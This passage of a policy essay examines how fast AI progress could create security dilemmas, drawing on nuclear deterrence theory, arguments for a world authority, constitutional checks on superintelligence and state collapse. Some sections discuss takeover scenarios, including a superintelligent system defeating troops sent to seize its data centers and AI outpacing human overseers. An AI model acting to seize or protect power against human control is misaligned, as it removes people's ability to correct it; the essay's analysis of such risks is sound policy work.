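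The speedup may also grow. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. Mowshowitz allows that the trend may not continue, because bottlenecks could appear or people could choose to stop.

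By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released the month before METR's assessment, found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Both reports may be right, since companies can use AI in different ways and METR measured progress on particular kinds of tasks. But on November 29 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A foreign government would probably give more weight to his later remark, because it describes the more threatening possibility.

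Faster progress in AI does not produce an equally fast shift in military power. Fearon's chapter in the RAND volume stresses that putting an idea to use takes time, because people have to build factories, produce weapons and train forces. The delay is shortest in cyber operations, since a developer can use a new model against foreign networks soon after training it. A major shift in cyber power within months is therefore plausible, while a comparable shift in conventional forces would probably take years. But a shift within three to seven years is now credible enough for a government to plan around, and that is enough to create pressure to strike before it happens.

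Secrecy makes such planning harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid accelerating other developers. That is a reasonable commercial and safety concern, but it means a rival government learns that progress has roughly doubled and sees little of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. If a developer and an evaluator with access to its data can disagree about whether the developer has passed a warning threshold, a foreign intelligence agency is likely to be much less certain.

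Better tests may not solve this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Governments may know that their window to act is closing but not whether it will close in six months or six years.

### Reducing the pressure to strike

A project could lower the pressure to strike by guaranteeing outsiders a worthwhile position after it becomes strong. In the worked example, outsiders needed a guaranteed share of about 0.29. That might mean hosting some of the project's chips, as Patell and Guest suggest, or getting early and permanent access to a share of its most useful technology. Growing more slowly would also help, especially if the project let others catch up between large advances.

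Some protective measures reduce the pressure to strike. The resilience and attack tracing that Mueller favors can make a preventive strike look futile or too risky, but a project that is fully secure against attack cannot also be vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. Keeping copies of a model in several countries under shared control might make a single quick strike pointless while still giving other governments some power over the project.

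The builders should also be careful about what they predict. Mueller warns countries in the lead against overselling the military value of AGI when a rival is already insecure. The newsletter Import AI (2025) raises the question of whether it is safer to teach policymakers how powerful AI may become or to say little about it. Saying little would leave governments unprepared for real dangers, and investors and technology companies would keep making bold claims. Officials could explain the risks without claiming that the first country to develop AGI will rule the world.

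Declining governments are often too certain about when they will be in danger. NSC 68 named 1954 as a critical date, when the Soviet Union might have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack, but no such attack came. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death. Expecting to become weaker is not enough to justify war. Before attacking, a government should also be able to say what its rival would take from it after the shift, and why an attack would do more than delay the loss.

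## Checking whether mutual vulnerability would restrain the rivals

If a project to secure humanity and a government that expects to fall behind it could each destroy the other's cities, the government might hold back from attacking the project, and the project might hold back from coercing the government. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can destroy the other and neither can prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union were mutually vulnerable for decades and never went to war with each other. Whether mutual vulnerability would restrain rivals with advanced AI depends on how much it restrained those two countries and on whether AI would end it.

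### The theory of the nuclear revolution

The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the main purpose of armed forces would have to change from winning wars to averting them. Jervis developed the idea most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Kenneth Waltz went further, arguing that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make the world more peaceful.

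The theory starts from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a surprise attack. Before nuclear weapons, an army usually had to beat the enemy's army before it could reach the cities behind it. Nuclear missiles can hit those cities at once, so even the losing side can destroy the winner. If 50 surviving warheads would ruin a country, it is no safer from them with 5,000 warheads of its own than with 500.

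Much of the security dilemma should then fade. Arms races become pointless, since extra weapons don't bring victory. Allies and buffer territory matter less. A neighbor's faster growth is less alarming because the neighbor cannot use its added wealth for conquest, which also weakens the case for preventive war. *Variable MADness* quotes Jervis's summary that the superpowers would stay at peace, have few crises and avoid pressing their advantages to the limit.

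The theory also relies on leaders' fear of losing control. If they were certain they could keep a war small, secure arsenals might make small wars safer to start, which scholars call the stability–instability paradox. Jervis answered that a limited war is still frightening because it can escalate even if nobody wants it to. But in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Kashmir, and the two countries fought for about two months. The war suggests that fear of escalation limits wars more reliably than it prevents them.

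In such a world, a shield over one's own cities counts as offensive. Suppose, for example, that a rival has 400 warheads and the shield stops 80 percent of those that arrive.

| What the shield's owner has | Warheads the rival can launch | Warheads that hit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a shield nor a disarming strike | 400 | 400 |
| The shield alone | 400 | 80 |
| A strike that destroys 95 percent of the rival's warheads | 20 | 20 |
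| Both | 20 | 4 |

The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, since 80 warheads would still ruin the country. It is most useful to a country that strikes first. When American officials explained this to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, he objected that defending one's people was moral. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such shields.

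### Why the superpowers kept racing

The arms race continued through the 1970s, although the theory implies that it should have died down by about 1970, when both sides had large forces. Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed* documents this with declassified records from 1969 to 1979. The United States invested heavily in weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, planned for long nuclear wars with follow-up strikes, and periodically looked for ways to protect its own population. In arms control talks, American negotiators tried to cap the number of weapons, a Soviet strength, without restricting the technology in which the United States was strong.

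Green thinks this was reasonable, because mutual vulnerability was more delicate than the theory assumed. A technical advance might leave one side's forces open to attack, so each side had to keep investing to stay safe. A government could also gain just by making its rival doubt that its own forces would survive, since the rival would then spend money protecting them and might behave more cautiously.

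Glaser, who helped build the theory, conceded part of this in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Green's book. The Americans could find Soviet missile submarines more easily than outside analysts knew at the time, and by the early 1970s experts expected Soviet silos to be highly vulnerable within about fifteen years. One American study from 1972 estimated that improved missiles could leave only 35 Soviet land-based long-range missiles intact. But the submarines were most exposed while the silos were still safe, and the Soviet Union later deployed missiles on trucks and trains, so it probably never lost the ability to retaliate massively. Glaser accepts that the theory needs qualifying but does not think it failed.

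Earlier defenders had blamed the race on military services and arms manufacturers, which seems partly right. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, used to joke with Russian colleagues that his real enemy had been Livermore, the other American laboratory. But Green found that civilian leaders in three administrations also supported weapons that could destroy Soviet forces. Those leaders may still have misread their situation. Glaser notes that the documents seldom show them working out how many Soviet warheads would survive an attack, or how Moscow would respond to the new weapons in the decade it took to build them.

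In *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, George Perkovich (2021) makes a simpler defense of the theory. Its claim that nuclear competition should wane is advice, which governments can ignore. But they could not use a nuclear lead to force other countries to comply with their demands. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions, but the alert had no visible effect.

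China long acted in line with the theory. Fiona Cunningham, writing with Talmadge and colleagues, points out that China kept a small force meant only for retaliation and did not try to match the superpowers. She also suggests that other countries may be building up their forces because the United States refuses to accept vulnerability. China has since changed course. According to *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of Green's book and three others critical of the theory, the US Defense Department expected in 2022 that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

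All four books accept that nuclear weapons made major war between their owners less likely. Even this is hard to prove, because trade, changing norms and the division of the world into two blocs might also explain the peace, and the results of statistical studies conflict. There is much better evidence that nuclear weapons discourage their owners from going to war than that they discourage them from arming.

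A project to secure humanity could therefore expect nuclear-armed rivals to avoid invading it and to go on arming against it.

### Better aim and better tracking

In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press argues that the means of disarming a rival have improved greatly since the Cold War. He and Keir Lieber made the same case in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). In the mid-1980s the best American ballistic missile typically missed by 183 meters. Recent upgrades have cut this to the equivalent of about 60 meters. Press calculates that two warheads aimed at one Russian silo had a 79 percent chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now. Better accuracy also makes it practical to aim three warheads at the same silo. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attack on 100 silos would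 go as follows.

| Warheads per silo | Chance of destroying each silo | Silos left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, in 1985 | 79% | 21 | Almost zero |
| Two, now | 96% | 4 | 2% |
| Three, now | 99.2% | 0.8 | 45% |

The improvement is large, but the attacker in the last row still has a worse than even chance of destroying every silo. It would also have to deal with missiles on trucks and submarines. Half an hour after a satellite spots a truck that can drive at 60 kilometers an hour, the truck could be anywhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometers, so the attacker has to keep tracking it. Press thinks tracking is getting easier, because drones and radar satellites can watch continuously and AI can pick out a launcher in the large volume of data. Missile defenses might then stop the few weapons that survived.

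The physicist Rachel Carr and the nuclear scientist Thomas MacDonald replied to Lieber and Press that better technology does not by itself amount to a new era. They wanted much stronger evidence that arms racing had become nearly inevitable. The figures for silos are solid, but the argument about mobile forces depends on what intelligence agencies can track, which outsiders cannot check.

### Whether advanced AI would end mutual vulnerability

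James Fearon, in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a lead in AI would not let a country overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. His example is North Korea, which has about half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now the United States can neither safely invade North Korea nor make it give up its weapons. Since America's present lead in wealth and arms doesn't change this, Fearon sees little reason to expect that a lead in AI would.

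To escape vulnerability, a country with advanced AI would need either a nearly perfect disarming strike or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon lists ways for a rival to defeat both, most of which need no advanced AI:

- It can cut the computers that control its weapons off from outside networks (air-gapping), and use printed tables of random codes to protect the radio links it still needs.
- It can choose routes and hiding places by something like a coin toss. No intelligence can predict the result without information it doesn't have.
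- It can deliver bombs without missiles, by smuggling them into the other country or sending them by sea. Russia, worried about American missile defenses, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation. Suppose its AI predicts a 99 percent chance of success, but its leaders see a 10 percent chance that the prediction rests on a mistake, which would reduce the chance of success to 50 percent. Their overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94 percent. That leaves about a 6 percent chance of losing cities, and even a smarter AI cannot remove that risk without a full rehearsal.

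To find every weapon at once, an attacker must combine radar, sound, images and intercepted signals into one picture. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on, Edward Geist argues that this can be too hard for any computer, because the number of possible interpretations grows explosively, and that a defender can make it harder still with decoys.

The best reply begins with the point that an attacker can rehearse the search for submarines, though not the war itself. If its sensors have followed every rival submarine for a year, it has good evidence about the hardest part of the plan without firing anything. Geist's argument also has a gap, because a problem that is intractable in general may be manageable in a particular sea with a dozen submarines, and results about what computers cannot do often depend on unproved assumptions. Press thinks AI may prove better at seeing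 through decoys than at making them.

Another weakness in Fearon's case is that the remedies could take too long. A new class of submarine takes a decade or more to build, so a country that suddenly learned to find the existing ones might have years to use that knowledge. Some of Fearon's remedies are quicker, but if police found a bomb hidden in a foreign city, the discovery could start the war the bomb was meant to deter. Rendall and colleagues also object that a threat isn't necessarily improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They compare people guessing how superintelligence might disarm them to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

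On balance Fearon seems right about large, varied arsenals such as Russia's, at least for the first years of transformative AI, because an attacker would need new sensors and weapons as well as new ideas. The case is weaker for small arsenals, including North Korea's. The great majority of states have no nuclear weapons, so mutual vulnerability would protect them from a project only through a nuclear-armed ally. Some might respond by seeking a bomb. The project would want to stop them for everyone's safety, but also for a selfish reason, because a nuclear-armed state is much harder to coerce.

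Nuclear retaliation is also a poor response to small harms. A government is unlikely to risk its own destruction because someone has disabled one of its data centers, and proposals to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage depend on this restraint. A project could likewise take power in many small steps, none of them serious enough to justify a nuclear war.

### What the fear of losing the deterrent can do

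A rival can behave dangerously merely because it believes it might lose its deterrent. Press expects governments with this fear to build more weapons and keep them ready to launch at short notice. Rendall and colleagues add that such governments may be quick to launch in a crisis, even if the danger is imaginary, and may hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as the "dead hand," to help ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed.

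Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival struck first, and 90 from retaliation if it struck first itself. Striking first makes sense only if the government is more than 90 percent sure that war is coming. If it believes that a first strike would reduce its loss to 20, the threshold falls to 20 percent. War is much less likely than that in peacetime, so even a vulnerable arsenal deters. In a bad crisis, the likelihood of war might approach or exceed the threshold, and each side also has to guess where the other thinks the threshold lies.

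Fearon considers a deliberate attack unlikely and worries more about this mutual fear. He recommends making retaliatory forces harder to destroy. A project could help by not interfering when its rivals do this, although its officers would probably see each new mobile launcher as a threat.

### Protecting humanity without protecting the builder

A project that protects its builder from every catastrophe also protects it from retaliation, so its rivals would lose their only means of resisting a much stronger power. But leaving the builder vulnerable forever would not provide existential security. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 39 percent.

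The conflict is narrower than it looks, because humanity can survive a war that destroys the builder's cities. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year, and one such war in ten would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. The risk of that outcome is 0.05 percent a year, or about 5 percent a century. If food reserves and remote refuges reduced the share to one war in a hundred, the risk would fall to about 0.5 percent a century, and every capital would remain as exposed to attack as before.

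| Protective measure | Effect on a rival's power to retaliate |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, masks and clean air | Almost none |
| Food reserves and refuges spread across many countries | Little, since cities stay exposed |
| Shelters for most of the builder's own population | Weakens it |
| Missile defense of the builder's cities | Weakens it, most of all after a first strike |
| Sensors that can find any hidden site or vehicle | Could remove it |

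The last row is the most awkward for a project to secure humanity. The sensors it would use to find secret laboratories could also find missile launchers. It might promise not to look in certain areas, but those would then be the best places to hide a laboratory. Refuges only reduce the damage from a war in which hundreds of millions of people might die. A builder that could prevent those deaths with a shield would find it very hard to explain to its citizens why it chose not to.

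### Whether shared disasters restrain in the same way

The threat of nuclear retaliation restrains a government because attacking would bring a disaster that it could probably avoid by refraining. A natural pandemic threatens both rivals whether or not they fight, so it gives them a reason to share data and vaccines but no reason to fear attacking each other. A contagious weapon is more like nuclear retaliation, because a government that used it might also fall victim to it.

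Loss of control over AI is a mixed case. A developer that races endangers itself, which ought to make it careful, but holding back protects it little if its rival races anyway. Suppose that losing control would be a loss of 100 for each side, and that the chance of it is 10 percent if only the rival races and 18 percent if both do. If the rival keeps control of its AI, a government that stayed out will be dominated, while one that joined has an even chance of avoiding this. If being dominated is a loss of 60, the government's expected loss is 64 if it stays out and about 43 if it joins, so it joins even though this nearly doubles the chance of losing control. It would stay out only if it thought domination less than about a sixth as bad as losing control.

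The shared danger therefore restrains rivals most when they have little fear of one another, which is when restraint is least needed. It also won't restrain a government that doubts the danger is real. Everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but officials disagree about whether AI could escape control at all.

Shared danger can still make agreement possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once they were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The Soviet Union had earlier rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, seeing the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share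 an idea of what stability would mean. Fearon thinks the United States and China could find a common interest in keeping AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists, but he expects enforcement to be far harder than for nuclear weapons because the same research produces medicines.

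## Weighing the case for a world authority over destructive technology

Deterrence leaves rival governments armed, and each has to keep relying on the other's caution. A more ambitious answer to the security dilemma is to end the anarchy that gives rise to it by creating a world authority. Here, a world authority means any body that can make binding decisions about the most destructive technologies and enforce them on every government. It would not have to collect taxes or run schools.

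The case for a world authority succeeds only if the danger cannot be managed without one, people are able to build one, and it would leave them safer than before.

### Violence interdependence

Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) starts from violence interdependence, which is how much harm parties can do to one another across the distance between them. It depends on geography and technology. An army that marches 20 kilometers a day needs 20 days to reach a capital 400 kilometers away, so the defenders have time to call up troops or find an ally, but a long-range missile crosses an ocean in about half an hour.

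People who live close together without a government have very high violence interdependence, because anyone can kill a sleeping neighbor. According to *The Long View*, a review of Deudney's book, he calls this condition "The First Anarchy" and sees republics and other governments as responses to it. European states also lived in anarchy with one another for centuries, but many survived because seas, mountains and slow armies limited the harm they could do.

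Deudney claims that anarchy becomes intolerable once the parties can do each other enough harm quickly enough. As weapons improve, people therefore need a common government over a larger area. Nuclear missiles have extended that area to the whole world.

The capacity for harm does not by itself make anarchy intolerable. British submarines could destroy many American cities within an hour, yet Americans see no need for a common government with Britain. Deudney's claim is more convincing over a long period, because friendly governments can become hostile while the weapons remain.

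### Herz on the territorial state

Herz had made a similar argument fifty years earlier, in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957). He assumed that people in the long run accept the authority of whoever can protect them. In the Middle Ages, this was often a lord with a castle or a town with walls. Once cannon could break the walls, protection required a larger territory with fortresses on its frontier, and the rulers who could provide this absorbed those who could not. As Stirk explains, Herz credited the insight to Leibniz, who thought a state had to be large enough to defend before it could be sovereign.

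Herz called the defended frontier a "hard shell." Blockades, propaganda and bombers had already weakened it by 1945, and atomic weapons bypassed it entirely. If authority belongs to whoever can protect people, states had lost their main claim to it, and the next larger unit that might claim it was the world.

Herz was wary of that conclusion. Stirk quotes a 1939 warning that a society under one dominant power would still contain domination, and that some people would prefer anarchy. In 1942 Herz wrote that world government would require an ideological and spiritual revolution.

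In 1968 he retreated from the 1957 article, calling it somewhat rash. He now saw signs of a "new territoriality," partly because long-range missiles had made foreign bases less important to the superpowers. But he feared it was almost too late for the territorial state to recover, and he expected the alternative to be chaos, not a world government.

His retreat reveals a gap in the original argument. People may need a larger authority once their state can't protect them, but it doesn't follow that they will build one. Most states kept their people's loyalty after they lost the power to keep bombs out. They still provided courts, pensions and a national identity, and a few could threaten to retaliate. Stirk notes that the League of Nations considered whether applicants could defend themselves, while the United Nations did not. Many states that could not defend themselves have survived since.

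### Four versions of the argument

The historian Campbell Craig makes the most direct case for a world state. In *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003), he describes how leading realists struggled with the hydrogen bomb, and how Morgenthau came to think that avoiding nuclear war would require a world state. Craig himself argues that deterrence has to succeed every time, because a single large failure would be a catastrophe. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), he argues that looser arrangements would not be enough, because governments that kept their sovereignty could rebuild their weapons in a crisis, and each would fear being the last to do so.

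In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt relies less on fear. He thinks that people and states also struggle for recognition, meaning acceptance as equals with rights of their own. Those denied it keep resisting, and better weapons make their resistance more damaging for everyone. In his account, governments therefore come to respect one another's sovereignty, then to settle disputes without war, then to defend one another, and finally to accept a common authority over the use of force. Wendt guessed that this would take one or two centuries. Members of his world state could keep their own armies, but only the common authority could make their use legitimate.

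Deudney prefers mutual restraints to a single hierarchy because a ruler whom nobody can resist may be as dangerous as an invader. He calls a structure in which members restrain one another "negarchy," and his historical model is the American Union from 1787 until 1861. The states had militias, so the Union had no monopoly on legitimate violence, but the states had too little independence to behave as rival powers.

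Such a union can endanger people who are not party to it. The restraints that protected American states from one another did not protect the people enslaved in them or stop the Union from taking land from Native nations and Mexico.

Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) applies to individuals as well as states. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Physicists in the 1930s would have drawn a black ball if they had discovered that anyone could make an atomic bomb from ordinary materials.

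Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every state's cooperation, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

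To see why he thinks civilization might need both preventive policing and global governance, suppose a million people could make a devastating weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any given year. Without policing, there would be one attack a year on average.

| Policing | Average number of attacks in a century |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Stops 99 percent of attempts everywhere | 1 |
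| Stops 99.99 percent everywhere | 0.01 |
| Stops 99.99 percent, but a tenth of the people live in countries that refuse to police them | About 10 |

Even excellent policing fails if some governments refuse to take part, so a world that invented such a technology would need a way to compel them.

### Whether the danger requires an authority

Craig's argument is strongest if the risk of nuclear war never falls, since even a small constant risk eventually makes war almost certain. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.5 percent and halves every twenty years, the total risk never exceeds about 14 percent. Hotlines, safer forces and better relations might produce such a decline without a world state, but new weapons could push the risk back up, so governments can't assume it will fall.

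Deterrence is a much poorer substitute against small groups, because they may have no territory to threaten or may not care whether they survive. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls the worst case a "recipe for ruin," meaning simple, inexpensive instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably find one if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

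Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on how people have prepared. A pathogen that would kill most of an unprotected population may be harmless to an immune one. The order of discovery matters too, since a missile shield built before large missile arsenals would have a different effect from one built afterwards. Nielsen reserves "dominant" for recipes that would be extremely difficult to defend against, no matter how people had prepared. Only these clearly require an authority that can stop people from using or even developing them. Masks, clean air and secure software may be enough to protect against the rest.

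Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that people worried about the far future underestimate how well markets and democracies have avoided predicted crises. This track record is good evidence about dangers that arrive gradually and allow people to learn from early harm. It is weaker evidence about a danger that could end civilization the first time it appears, because nobody would have survived to record such a failure.

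### Whether people could build one

Surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes may be affordable. He imagines everyone wearing a device that continuously records sound and video, with software and human officers watching for dangerous activity, and estimates the cost at less than 1 percent of world output. Persuading the strongest governments to submit to inspection would be much harder than paying for it. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself, and none has shown much interest in giving up that power.

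Wendt's theory is an attempt to explain how governments could get past this obstacle. In a 2005 reply, Vaughn Shannon objected that leaders can make choices that prevent the outcome Wendt predicts. The record so far can support either of them. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because colonies won recognition as independent states. Wendt could answer that governments will join a larger union only after others have accepted them as equals. But a process that takes one or two centuries would be too slow if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

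Governments have built narrower authorities more quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and has an organization that can inspect its members' chemical plants. An authority over DNA synthesis or the largest AI training runs would be easier to build than a world state, but it would still need a way to stop a great power that broke its rules.

### Whether an authority would make people safer

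A world authority could become a tyranny with no outside power to oppose it and no foreign country to receive refugees. How much this danger should count depends on when it can arise. Suppose the chance of extinction or permanent collapse is 5 percent a century without an authority and 1 percent with one, and that permanent tyranny would be equally bad. If the risk of tyranny recurs every century, the authority is worth having only if that risk is below about 4 percent each time. If the risk exists only at the founding, people planning for a thousand years could accept a chance of up to about 34 percent.

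Changes of leadership and new technology give reasons to expect the danger of tyranny to return after an authority is founded, which makes the 4 percent threshold more realistic. People who favor an authority often assume instead that the danger is greatest at the founding and that good institutions will be safe once established. These figures also treat tyranny and extinction as equally bad. Someone who thinks life under a tyranny would still be worth living, or that the tyranny might end, could accept a larger risk of it.

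A world authority can also make an honest mistake that nobody can correct. Portugal turned down Columbus, but Spain paid for his voyage. Under a single authority, he would have had no second court to ask. Similarly, if a world authority banned a valuable medicine, no country could use it and show that the ban was wrong. Limiting the authority to a few technologies and reviewing its rules regularly would help, but with a technology it believed could be catastrophic, the authority would have to prevent the experiment that might prove it wrong.

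Waltz objected in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the prospect of a world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war, since each would want to control that government. He pointed out that the bloodiest wars of the century after Napoleon took place within states. China's Taiping Rebellion, for example, may have killed 20 million people. Deudney's American model also ended in a civil war, and a world authority that broke down could bring back the security dilemma it was meant to end. Defenders can reply that civil wars are rare in well-governed countries, and that rebels without nuclear weapons would do less damage than two nuclear powers at war, though the second reply applies only if the authority has disarmed its members.

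### Constitutional restraint and superintelligence

Deudney and Devanshu Singh extended the republican approach to superintelligence in a 2024 essay for *Isonomia Quarterly*. In *Why Isonomia Quarterly?*, the magazine's editor, Christensen (2024), describes their subject as how constitutional republicanism can help solve the problem of superintelligence. In Deudney's terms, an uncontrolled race to build superintelligence would be too close to anarchy, while a single ruler with the only such system would be too close to hierarchy.

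*The Enlightened Absolutists*, by Andy Hall, also recommends using the tools of constitutional design, from Polybius to Madison, to guard against AI dictatorship. In one of its scenarios, a company becomes too powerful for any government to regulate. In another, a state uses AI to monitor its people and predict their actions so well that they cannot organize an opposition.

A constitution could require several members of the authority to approve any use of its most dangerous powers. Suppose there are five members, each with a 20 percent chance of approving an abuse of power and a 10 percent chance of refusing to act against a real danger. If they decide independently, the authority's chances of abusing its power and of failing to act depend on how many members must approve.

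| Approvals required | Chance that the members allow an abuse | Chance that they fail to stop a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | Almost zero |
| Three | 6% | 1% |
| Five | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring three approvals is much safer than letting one member act alone or giving everyone a veto. This supports Deudney's preference for a structure between anarchy and hierarchy, but only if the members are independent. Five close allies may make the same mistake, and five officials who rely on advice from the same superintelligent system may all approve what it recommends.

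Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that governance theory has always assumed that the governing and the governed have comparable cognitive abilities. Courts and legislatures can restrain a president partly because they can understand the president's actions. They may not be able to understand the actions of an AI system far more capable than they are, so a world authority's members might each need strong AI of their own to check the system.

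Restraints also have to survive a direct challenge. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develops the first superintelligence and the head of the program decides to seize power. If the president sent troops to capture the data centers, the system could defeat them. A written constitution would be little use in this case. The members would need physical controls that the system's operator could not override, such as separate keys to the data centers, and these would have to be in place before the system could defeat an army.

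### The transition problem

Whoever builds a world authority, even a well-designed one, looks like a conqueror until it exists, because nobody can yet hold the builder to the rules it promises to obey. This is a version of the commitment problem, and outsiders have to decide whether to resist while resistance can still work.

The United States faced this problem in 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented its plan for international control of atomic energy. Under the plan, a new authority would own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities worldwide, and no government could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls took effect. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first, so each government was asking the other to bear the greater risk during the transition.

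Some supporters of world government were willing to pressure countries into joining. Bertrand Russell argued that year that if the Soviet Union refused to join an international authority, other countries should press it to join, even at the risk of war. He wanted to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, but Soviet leaders could hardly have told his policy apart from a plan to defeat them while only America had atomic bombs.

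A project could also become a world authority without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first developer of AGI might gain a large enough technological lead to decide what happens to everyone else. Other countries might prevent this by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until they got access to the developer's models. The prospect of a world government would make excluded countries more likely to steal models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

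Forethought therefore thinks this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by several democracies under temporary rules, with major benefits for outsiders and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Voting shares would be weighted by country but fixed, so a member could not gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. But Forethought is still reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power, so China would receive benefits and promises from a body it could not outvote, which would not solve its commitment problem.

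Temporary rules have worked in at least one case. Intelsat, the international satellite organization, began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the American participant about 61 percent of the votes. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member at 40 percent. This is encouraging evidence that a dominant founder can give up control, but Intelsat's satellites did not give the United States the power to refuse to do so. If a founder of a world authority gained a decisive advantage during the interim period, it could cancel the renegotiation.

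Building the authority slowly would make it less threatening, because a builder can compensate its rivals more easily for a gradual loss of power than for a sudden one. The authority could begin with inspection, add limits on the largest training runs after each member had tested the inspectors, and gain enforcement powers last. At each stage, outsiders would need some way to resist if the builder broke its promises.

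Fast AI progress leaves less time for this approach, and a government could use the early stages to gain time for a secret program. The best time to try it is probably before any member has a large lead, because each member then has a reason to accept limits on whoever wins the race.

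## Foreseeing security dilemmas when a central authority is weak or breaks down

Even a well-designed world authority might fail, as empires and federations have. Its members would then have to protect themselves again, perhaps with few weapons left and little idea of what their neighbors intended. The closest evidence comes from states whose governments collapsed and left ethnic or religious groups to defend themselves.

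### Posen on collapsing states

When Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union broke apart in 1991, Serbs and Croats went to war but Russians and Ukrainians did not. Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, argued that when a central government collapses, its peoples are immediately in anarchy, and each has to decide quickly whether its neighbors are a threat. He rejected the popular explanation that communism had merely suppressed ancient hatreds, because it could not account for why war broke out in one case and not the other.

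Neighbors can learn little about a new group's intentions from its weapons. The group usually has mostly infantry, and how dangerous infantry is depends on how many people will fight and how hard. The speeches and broadcasts that unite a group for its own defense also make it better at attacking, so outsiders cannot tell defensive mobilization from offensive. They look instead at what the group did the last time nobody restrained it. The old regime has often distorted that record, families have passed down their own versions, and politicians now retell it to win support. Posen expects most groups to assume the worst about their neighbors' intentions.

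Attack may also have the advantage over defense. If some of a group's members live in isolated pockets of the other group's territory, the rest of the group may think only a fast offensive can save them. Small armed bands can terrorize civilians into leaving a town far more easily than anyone can guard every town. Groups also inherit unequal shares of the old army and build their new states at different speeds, so a group that is temporarily ahead has a reason to attack early.

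| | Croats and Serbs | Russians and Ukrainians |
|---|---|---|
| **Remembered history** | Mass killings in the Second World War, in which about 487,000 Serbs and 207,000 Croats died | No comparable massacre, though Ukrainians might come to blame Russians for the famine of the early 1930s |
| **Isolated members** | Serbs in scattered pockets of Croatia | 12 million Russians in Ukraine, many of them near the border |
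| **Expected shift in power** | Serbia was well ahead but likely to lose its lead | Russia was about three times as strong and likely to stay so |
| **Nuclear weapons** | None | On both territories |

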